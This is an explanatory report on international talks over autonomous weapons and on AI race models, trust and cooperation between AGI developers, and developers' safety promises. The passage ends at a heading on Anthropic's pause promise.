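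On the Monday, Russia delayed the conference's discussion of autonomous weapons by blocking the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The day before, Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, had described the expected dispute as one over whether and when the European Union, an observer, could speak. The conference decides by consensus and cannot formally begin its work without an agenda, so a state can delay a treaty without arguing against it.

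Delegations then worked on the mandate behind closed doors. The sequence of drafts comes from Løvold's newsletter at Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other news reports agree with it about the start and the finish. Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's version, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the operative words were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate, had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A new sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

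On Friday afternoon the draft on screen referred to a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. Overnight this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts and "the presumption of a protocol". The next version dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone, leaving an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference ended just before five on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian.

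The majority may have made the wrong concessions. Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow negotiations of any kind. If so, Russia objected to negotiating at all, yet the treaty's supporters spent most of the night weakening the language on a protocol. They had some reason to, because the United States preferred voluntary norms and would probably have resisted a commitment to a protocol. Switzerland and Norway had also said in September that they could accept a mix of binding and non-binding parts, so the weaker language was not purely a concession to opponents. But the supporters ended up with no commitment to negotiate and no commitment to a protocol.

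The consensus rule also makes it hard to assign blame, because once one state has refused a word, no other state needs to object to it. Jurist attributed the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while The Guardian's account, as Bot Mutiny relays it, centres on Russian objections. The last objections that Løvold described were Russia's. It is unknown whether the United States would have blocked the two o'clock draft on its own, because it never had to decide.

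Under the new mandate, the expert group will draft provisions in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether the parties should adopt them as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The group needs consensus to agree on a draft, and the parties need it to adopt a protocol, so the states that object to binding rules can still block them.

### Where the main military powers stood

Press accounts disagree about who resisted a treaty apart from Russia and the United States. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, also a summary of The Guardian, adds that the United Kingdom, France and Germany "resisted being bound". Le Poidevin lists India and Turkey as supporters of the American position. The delegates' own statements at the September preparatory meeting allow a more careful answer:

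| State | What its delegate asked for in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | A new mandate for a group that "should remain a forum for discussions" |
| United States | A mandate of several years, with more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| India | Enough time to "continue deliberations" and compare how states apply the agreed elements |
| Israel | To "continue the constructive discussion" under whatever mandate the parties choose |
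| China | A "mutually acceptable mandate" and the continuous development of rules within the CCW |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that builds on the September text and can "command broad support" |
| Germany | Further work on "a meaningful instrument" |
| France | A new mandate, which "could be a mandate for negotiations", with openness to other options |

None of the eight asked for a legally binding protocol. France came closest by accepting negotiations on an instrument, but it did not insist on them. Germany and Britain supported the process but did not say clearly what it should produce. China's statement is as compatible with guidelines as with a treaty. Although India did not reject a binding instrument outright, it wanted more deliberation, so Le Poidevin's grouping seems fair.

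In October, only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that asked the CCW to begin negotiations. China, India, Britain, France and Germany supported the resolution, abstained or did not vote. This evidence doesn't support grouping the three European governments with Russia. BriefTea's sentence can still be accurate, because a government can agree to negotiate an instrument and resist being bound by it. The governments may also have changed their positions in private in November.

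### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States both argue that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons. On this view, a treaty would either repeat existing rules or add restrictions that technology would soon make obsolete. The United States therefore favours guidelines. Its delegate proposed that states exchange information about how they meet their existing obligations, to build confidence.

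Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written with machines that choose targets in mind. In September, the American delegate had come close to conceding this by listing how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons among the questions the group needed more time to consider.

If the rules still need that much explaining, an army that wants to follow them cannot simply look up the answer. The concession leaves open whether the explanation should come in a treaty or a manual.

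Turkey's reservation suggests a second difficulty, that "existing law" differs from state to state. Turkey, the United States, India and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, so they accept some of its rules only as far as they regard them as customary law. A protocol on autonomous weapons could give all its parties the same duty to review a weapon before using it, whereas relying on existing law leaves the difference in place. But the states with the fewest duties now could also decline to join the new protocol, which weakens the case for a treaty.

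### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists cite several totals, which measure different things:

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 128 | Parties to the CCW, each of which can block a decision |
| Over 70 | States ready, by March 2026, to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft |
| 98 | States that supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, midway through the November 2026 conference |
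| 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | First Committee vote of 6 November 2025, which asked the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | First Committee vote of 29 October 2026, which asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The two votes have the largest totals but are the weakest evidence of support for a treaty. All UN members may vote in the First Committee, including more than 60 that are not parties to the CCW, and neither resolution required the instrument to be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the 2025 text "a modest approach" and expressed disappointment that it did not demand immediate negotiations. The 2026 resolution was firmer, and seven more states voted for it.

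The most relevant figure is the 98 states counted in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This is the campaign's own tally, and according to Jurist, it combines states that want a binding instrument with states that are only open to negotiating one. Still, 98 is about three-quarters of the number of CCW parties. That much support would probably have been enough to start negotiations under a two-thirds rule like the one that governed the landmine talks.

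### Is the new mandate progress?

The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Negotiators said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work.

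Optimists can point to the change in the group's mandate. The 2023 mandate required the group to formulate elements of an instrument, while the 2026 mandate requires it to write the instrument by a deadline. Critics answer that nobody knows what the instrument is. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that any mandate aimed at less than a protocol would waste resources and that states should reject it. The new mandate advances the drafting, but the states that oppose binding rules have conceded nothing on legal force.

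The parties to the CCW adopted Protocol V, a binding agreement on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. It requires its parties to help clear unexploded shells and bombs after a conflict. Bot Mutiny and BriefTea therefore go too far when they repeat The Guardian's statement that the CCW has made no new law on weapons in 30 years. The statement is nearly right if it refers only to restrictions on particular weapons, because the last of those date from the amended mines protocol of 1996, and Protocol V deals mainly with cleaning up after weapons that armies may still use.

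The treaty's supporters can also take some encouragement from the history of Protocol V. In 2002 the parties gave a group a mandate to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without calling it a protocol, and a year later they adopted a protocol. The use of a vague noun in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a treaty. But the 2002 mandate did include the verb "negotiate", and clearing old shells didn't interfere with any country's plans for future weapons.

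### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concluded after the conference that states which want legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Isabelle Jones of Stop Killer Robots had urged them to do so after an earlier conference ended in deadlock. The two main options are a treaty negotiated through the General Assembly and a stand-alone treaty among willing states.

The General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by majority vote, so Russia and the United States could not block them. It did this for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was adopted in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Arms Trade Treaty is a more hopeful example. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference in 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. China joined in 2020, although Russia has not joined and the United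 States never ratified it.

A UN General Assembly process would include the states outside the CCW and could cover the use of autonomous weapons by police and border forces as well as in war. Informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, were a small start, but the resolution later that year did not order more. Some of the 163 governments that voted for negotiations in the CCW would probably hesitate if asked directly to move them to the Assembly.

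A stand-alone treaty could be stricter. Its supporters could invite only governments that accept the goal, as Canada and Norway did for landmines and cluster munitions, and restore provisions dropped from the September text, such as the prohibition on unpredictable weapons. They could also add the ban on anti-personnel systems that the ICRC wants. But most states that are building the weapons would not join, and Singapore's delegate argued in September that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" without them. India warned against parallel sets of rules, and Russia, which has a veto in the Geneva talks, called any other forum counterproductive.

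Talks outside the CCW would also need a government to lead them. Norway, which started the cluster munition talks, told the September meeting that the CCW was "uniquely well suited" to the task. Brazil called it the best path but added that the objective "cannot be indefinitely postponed". Belgium warned in October that a failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. The new mandate gives such governments a respectable reason to wait until 2028. It doesn't forbid them to start talks elsewhere in the meantime, and waiting will make it harder to persuade armies that have by then built their tactics around autonomous weapons.

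## Why did early writers on AGI look to trust between developers?

The campaigners in Geneva could name the governments they needed to bind, but people who worried about AGI in the mid-2010s could not. They expected any race to be between a few research teams, and in an early mathematical model of such a race, the danger depended on how much each team stood to lose if another won. On that view, building trust between developers reduces the risk directly and does not require a treaty.

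### The teams they had in mind

The leading AI laboratories of the time were unusually open. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) described how researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. The companies allowed this partly because the most talented young researchers wanted to build a reputation and preferred employers who let them publish. Staff and interns also moved between laboratories and took ideas with them.

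Early writers had reason to think that an informal norm could spread through such a community. Its leaders shared some values too. Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun, who ran competing laboratories, had both signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. But Bostrom also noted that many other companies were more secretive, particularly those whose AI work was closer to a product.

Supporters of a treaty banning AGI would have had no victims to show diplomats, whereas landmine campaigners could introduce them to people who had lost legs. Nobody knew what AGI would look like, so a ban would also have been hard to define. Many of the people who feared AGI also wanted someone to build it. Bostrom thought that superintelligence could bring extreme prosperity and far longer lives, and that even the near-term effects of faster AI progress were probably good. A ban would give up those benefits, while better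 conduct among developers might keep them.

### The 2013 race model

Armstrong and colleagues had already formalized the worry about a race in 2013, with a model in which n teams compete to build the first AGI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

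A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, while the capabilities of two rivals differ by about three points on average, so a team gains little by being reckless. If μ is 0.1, a team with no precautions beats a completely safe one, no matter how capable the safe team is.

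The model's predictions come from its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because in 2013 research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Suppose that every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers cutting its level by a tiny amount ε:

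1. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
2. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
3. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. Safety falls as enmity rises, because losing is worse for each team. It also falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

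With private information, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. Its equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The strongest team still wins, and the average risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is at most en − e + 1.

With public information, every team knows every team's capability. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level s, where Δ is the gap between their capabilities. Overtaking would give the runner-up a payoff of at most s − Δ, and staying second gives it (1 − e)s, so it stays second as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. The average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is no more than e. For larger μ, it is that expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

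For two teams and μ = 1, the risks of disaster are:

| Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

When e = 1 and teams have no information, each chooses s = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5. With private information, a team's safety level is half its capability. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of two-thirds, so the winner's safety level averages one-third. With public information, the winner's safety level equals the gap between the two teams' capabilities, which also averages one-third.

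Doubling μ to 2 at the same enmity lowers the three risks to 0, 0.33 and 0.42. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change μ, which depends mostly on the technology, except perhaps by favouring lines of research in which recklessness adds little speed.

### Why enmity matters more than its name suggests

Lower enmity reduces the risk regardless of what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could lower it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects, and summarized this advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". Later work on rival states suggests the same. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

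Merging also reduces the number of teams, which usually lowers the risk. With five teams instead of two, at e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk without information rises from 50% to 80%. The exception is when information is private and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives some recent support to the general warning about crowded races, citing a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

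Enmity in this model is what a team loses when a rival succeeds, whether or not the teams are hostile to each other. Two companies that despise each other could therefore lower it by agreeing to share the profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such an agreement to the model. It took the idea from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI.

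If companies value a donated dollar half as much as one they keep, a pledge to give away 50% of the prize cuts effective enmity from 1 to 0.67. In the two-team example with public information, the risk then falls from 0.67 to 0.52. Bova and colleagues proposed having the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company has to go first. Enforcement is harder to solve, because the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any lawsuit against it. The contract therefore reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it, since companies that don't trust each other have little reason to believe such a promise.

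### Does knowing about rivals make a race more dangerous?

In the 2013 model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows anything about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low, as it is at e = 0.5, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can take full precautions without losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advised teams to share what they know about capabilities only when both enmity and μ are low. They conceded in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The concession is awkward because the best way to reduce enmity may require openness, which can increase risk in their model.

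The warning about information has held up less well than the advice about enmity. In the 2013 model, the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so a higher score only improves the odds. They found public information safer than private information, except in races where a small lead almost settles the outcome. Public information leads rivals to cut corners on safety when it reveals a narrow gap and to compete less when it reveals a wide one, and the second effect is usually larger. Their historical example is the race for the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

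*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed over time, whereas teams in the 2013 model choose once. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Transparency about capabilities helps sustain mutual restraint in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

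Fudenberg and Koh also found that selfish firms can sometimes restrain themselves without trust. The firms race when the hazard is low, but racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium once the hazard is high enough. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Trust would probably help most in this middle range. It would help less in the high-hazard cases that early writers on AGI feared most, provided the firms recognised how dangerous their situation was.

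### What the 2013 model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues listed several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only a vague idea of one another's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and are uncertain how safe their own work is. The last matters most for the case for trust, because teams in the model skimp on safety only to win. A real company with no competitors might still skimp to save money or because it misjudged the danger, and trust between developers would not address either cause.

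The model also treats precautions only as something that slows development. Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, questioned this in *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 reading-group guide to the chapter on collaboration in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that customers may reward careful companies, and that an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. Another member of the group replied that even if such incentives exist, they shouldn't distract from cases where incentives work against safety. Both points are fair. Brundage's point suggests that the formulas overstate the risk for ordinary products, but it applies less to an AI whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe, since customers can't punish a company after that.

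The model has no governments, so nobody can fine a careless team, take over its project or enter the race for reasons of national security. This was a natural simplification for a theory about a few research groups in 2013, but it means the model can show only that reducing enmity is better than doing nothing, not that voluntary cooperation works better than law.

Real people may not behave like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe option, worth one step of progress, and an unsafe one, worth one and a half steps and more money. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum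 was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

Among the 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk-taking, though the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. Players tended to return to safety after the opponent played safe, which is encouraging for the developer model because it suggests that restraint can spread as well as recklessness. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and in their game a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AGI disaster would hurt everyone.

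### The common good principle

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" as a way to lower enmity between developers before anyone knows who is ahead. It holds that developers should build superintelligence solely to benefit humanity as a whole and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A team that expects its rivals to keep this principle also expects a share of whatever they achieve, so its enmity toward them (e in the race model) is lower.

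According to the reading-group guide, Bostrom favored starting early because everyone can accept fair terms while nobody knows who will gain most from collaboration. That early, however, few people think the matter important enough to negotiate about. A broad principle suits this stage because endorsing it requires little sacrifice. Bostrom suggested that a company could adopt it and still pay its shareholders all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. The windfall clause later turned this suggestion into a proposed contract.

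He also thought the parties might find sharing easier than they expected. He reasoned that people usually gain less from each additional dollar, so a modest share of an enormous prize could satisfy them almost as well as the whole. This might stop being true if money could buy extra years of life.

One participant in the reading group objected that everyone would favour the principle beforehand, but whoever gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it. This is probably the principle's main weakness. Developers can easily endorse it while AGI is remote, so their endorsement is weak evidence of what they would do with a working system. The best reply is that employees, donors and rivals can later hold a company to a public promise, but that is true only if the company still depends on them once it has a working system.

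### Which kinds of openness are safe?

Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 and made openness part of its name. Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". In a 2017 analysis in the journal Global Policy, Bostrom agreed that openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits, but he thought that whether openness was desirable depended on what a laboratory was open about.

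He considered openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much else. A team that publishes a technique for controlling AI makes its rivals safer without making them much faster. Openness about goals, values and governance is generally welcome too, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners in order to win.

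Openness about science and source code is riskier. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose that making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after everything else works, or that a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead can accept either handicap. In a close race, a developer who accepted it would lose the lead to someone less careful, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them would go ahead with an unsafe AI.

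In this analysis, openness about capabilities can help governments and the public prepare, because they know what AI can do and what developers expect next. But Bostrom cited the 2013 model, in which the same knowledge could intensify the race.

He allowed that if AGI is a long way off, today's discoveries will have spread by the time they matter, so a laboratory could publish freely at first and become secretive later. But a policy of openness that a laboratory can reverse is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. The laboratories' openness in 2016 was therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it looked, since they could have been open because they still had little to lose by sharing.

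In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) summarised his view that developers can usually share strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, but that releasing technical information may worsen a race in the long run. She added that papers are less dangerous than code because it is hard to rebuild a system from a paper alone. A laboratory could also publish the code that defines an AI's objective but not the code that pursues it, so that outsiders could check whose values the AI served. She wanted the leading companies to write joint guidelines, but admitted that it is rather difficult to verify how much a company is sharing.

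Bostrom suggested practical ways to align developers' interests, including owning shares in one another, running joint research ventures and pledging to collaborate. He also mentioned a trusted neutral party that could monitor progress at different laboratories and help settle disputes. With such a monitor, developers would depend less on trust because they would no longer have to take one another's word.

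### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, applied the same concern to companies that sell AI products. They asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety, and answered that regulation, liability and customers penalize carelessness. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers and regulators find it hard to judge how safe a system is, companies can move to another country, and lawsuits are little use after a catastrophe. The companies might therefore have to solve the problem among themselves.

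In their analysis, a company cooperates if it keeps investing enough in safety and defects if it doesn't. Let p be the probability it assigns to its rival's cooperating. Its payoff is a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only the rival cooperates, and d if neither does. It should cooperate if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Five factors make this more likely:

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
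|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher p | A laboratory admits outside visitors and explains its decisions about what to release |
| Shared upside | A higher a | Two companies work together on a health project that benefits both |
| Low exposure | A higher b | Companies share solutions to safety problems, so a careful one loses less time |
| Low advantage | A lower c | A regulator fines a company that skips safety tests |
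| Shared downside | A lower d | Customers refuse to buy unsafe AI, so everyone loses if everyone is careless |

Trust is only one of the five factors, and it can be useless without the others. For example, suppose a company gets 8 if it and its rival both cooperate, 0 if only it cooperates, 10 if only it defects, and 3 if both defect. Even if the company is certain that its rival will cooperate, it does better by defecting, since 10 is more than 8. Trust begins to matter in this example only after a regulator changes the payoffs. If a fine lowers the 10 to 6, the company should cooperate whenever it believes its rival is more than 60% likely to cooperate.

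Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because a company that defects can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues therefore thought that single-round examples make people too pessimistic. They also thought that AI development may have no finishing line, only a continuing struggle to stay ahead. But they acknowledged that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round. Their optimism therefore applies better to gradual competition over products than to the sudden, decisive race that Bostrom and others feared.

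They recommended four strategies:

- **Correct mistaken beliefs**, such as the idea that companies can safely ignore the risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. Joint statements like the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles help by showing each developer that others share its concerns.
- **Collaborate on research**, for instance by building shared datasets for safety work, as far as competition law allows.
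- **Open development to outside scrutiny**, for instance by paying people who find flaws. OpenAI had recently released its language model GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse.
- **Reward high standards**, perhaps with early access to the newest computing hardware.

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues cited, was an attempt by one developer to act on the same concern about racing.

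The most useful evidence in Askell and colleagues' paper comes from two older industries. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. The industry had also founded the institute in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident showed every operator how much a competitor's mistake could harm it. AGI developers in the 2010s had no such regulator and no such accident to learn from.

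### Asilomar and CERN

The 1975 Asilomar conference is a better precedent for acting before anyone has been hurt. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he held off. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Researchers largely complied. The following February some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar and agreed to replace the pause with rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and some had to wait. For riskier work, the participants recommended weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

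Voluntary restraint on recombinant DNA research worked partly because academic biologists shared norms, knew one another and cared about their reputations. They also feared that politicians would impose something harsher. Public funding helped enforce the norms, since the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and could withhold grants from scientists who ignored them. The commercial stakes were still small. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique, but Genentech, the first prominent company built on it, opened only in 1976. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, although most followed them voluntarily. The restrictions were also temporary, because regulators relaxed them within a few years when the feared accidents didn't happen.

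Asilomar had much less influence on states. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, but their government was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme. An agreement among researchers could make university laboratories safer, but it could not restrain a government that wanted the technology for war.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a precedent for pooling the work itself. *Superintelligence 28* listed CERN's Large Hadron Collider, along with Concorde and the International Space Station, among the international projects worth studying, and in 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI. In the race model, merging every team into one joint project would end the race. But CERN is an odd example for the developer model, because governments created it by treaty. Twelve European states signed its convention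 in 1953, and its members pay according to their national income. Few of them could have afforded a large accelerator alone, and they had little to fight over, since a new particle had no commercial or military use.

The AGI developers of the 2010s shared some of the biologists' norms, and most of their researchers had trained in universities that valued publication. But they had no common public funder. Companies, investors and wealthy donors paid for most of the leading work, so no agency could withhold money from a careless laboratory. The commercial prize was already large in 2014, when Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind, and in the theory of a race to AGI, the final prize is larger than any before it.

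A joint AGI project would also have to abandon one of CERN's defining rules, which requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. If the project published its code, any group with enough computing power could use it to start a rival project. Bostrom thought that an international AGI project might instead need almost complete isolation from the outside world, a level of security that the reading-group guide describes as nearly infeasible.

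## What have AI developers promised one another, and what became of the promises?

Since 2016, AI developers have mostly kept the promises that demanded little of them, such as holding meetings and publishing safety plans. Their record on promises to stop work is weaker. OpenAI has not publicly acted on the one it made in 2018, and in early 2026 Anthropic withdrew one it had made in 2023. Later that year, many people who build AI decided that the whole industry needed to slow down, but competition law may forbid their employers from agreeing to do so.

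### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

When OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, it was a non-profit laboratory with no major product to sell. It feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In the 2013 race model, such a promise would help when teams know one another's capabilities, because a runner-up that credibly stops competing lets the leader take every precaution.

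OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It would have to judge how close a rival was to building AGI, whether the rival was careful enough and whether its values were acceptable. If OpenAI gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 70% chance, it could go on competing, because it would not expect the rival to build it first. The rival, which knows its own unpublished results better than OpenAI's, might make the opposite estimate, so both would go on competing.

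The promise doesn't apply to a careless project close to AGI, although OpenAI might feel the most pressure to race against that kind of rival. OpenAI didn't explain what it would do if two careful rivals were equally close. It also wrote in the charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gave it a reason to make sure it never had to give way.

No competitor could make OpenAI keep the promise, since a charter is not a contract. OpenAI came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, when its board, having just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly approached Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger. Anthropic declined, and within days pressure from employees and investors brought Altman back. The directors did not publicly invoke the charter. But the episode suggests that a board that wanted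 to honour the promise would need the consent of employees and investors, who could lose a great deal of money as a result.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work and did not repeat the promise. In the closest passage, Altman expected that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This expectation is weaker than a commitment, and Altman did not suggest letting a competitor win. The new wording is broader in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is ahead.

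Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, but gave no reason for leaving this one out. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, so the company had neither renewed the promise nor withdrawn it. A rival would be unwise to rely on the promise when deciding how many precautions it could take.

### Industry bodies and the Seoul commitments

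Other promises came from groups of companies:

| Body or agreement | What the companies promised | Trigger for stopping work | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016), founded by Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft | To study and discuss good practice, together with charities and academics | None | Guidance on subjects such as AI-generated images and video |
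| Frontier Model Forum (2023), founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | To support safety research and share good practice | None | A research fund, and a 2025 agreement to exchange information about threats and weaknesses |
| Seoul commitments (2024), made by 16 companies at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain | To publish a safety plan by February 2025 and set limits on acceptable risk | A severe risk that a company cannot bring below its own limit | Many companies published plans, but some missed the deadline |

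The campaign group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it had found no sign that membership changed how the companies behaved. The Frontier Model Forum's exchanges are more useful to a company racing its competitors, because learning from one of them how to fix a weakness reduces the time it loses by being careful. But neither body ever asked a member to hold back a model.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company that could not keep a severe risk below its limit was not to develop or deploy the model at all. However, each company sets its own limit and measures its own risk, so it can keep the commitment by choosing a generous limit. The companies' plans were due at the 2025 Paris summit. Anthropic, which had already published one, welcomed the plans in a statement on the summit but wanted governments to enforce transparency about them.

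### Anthropic's promise to pause

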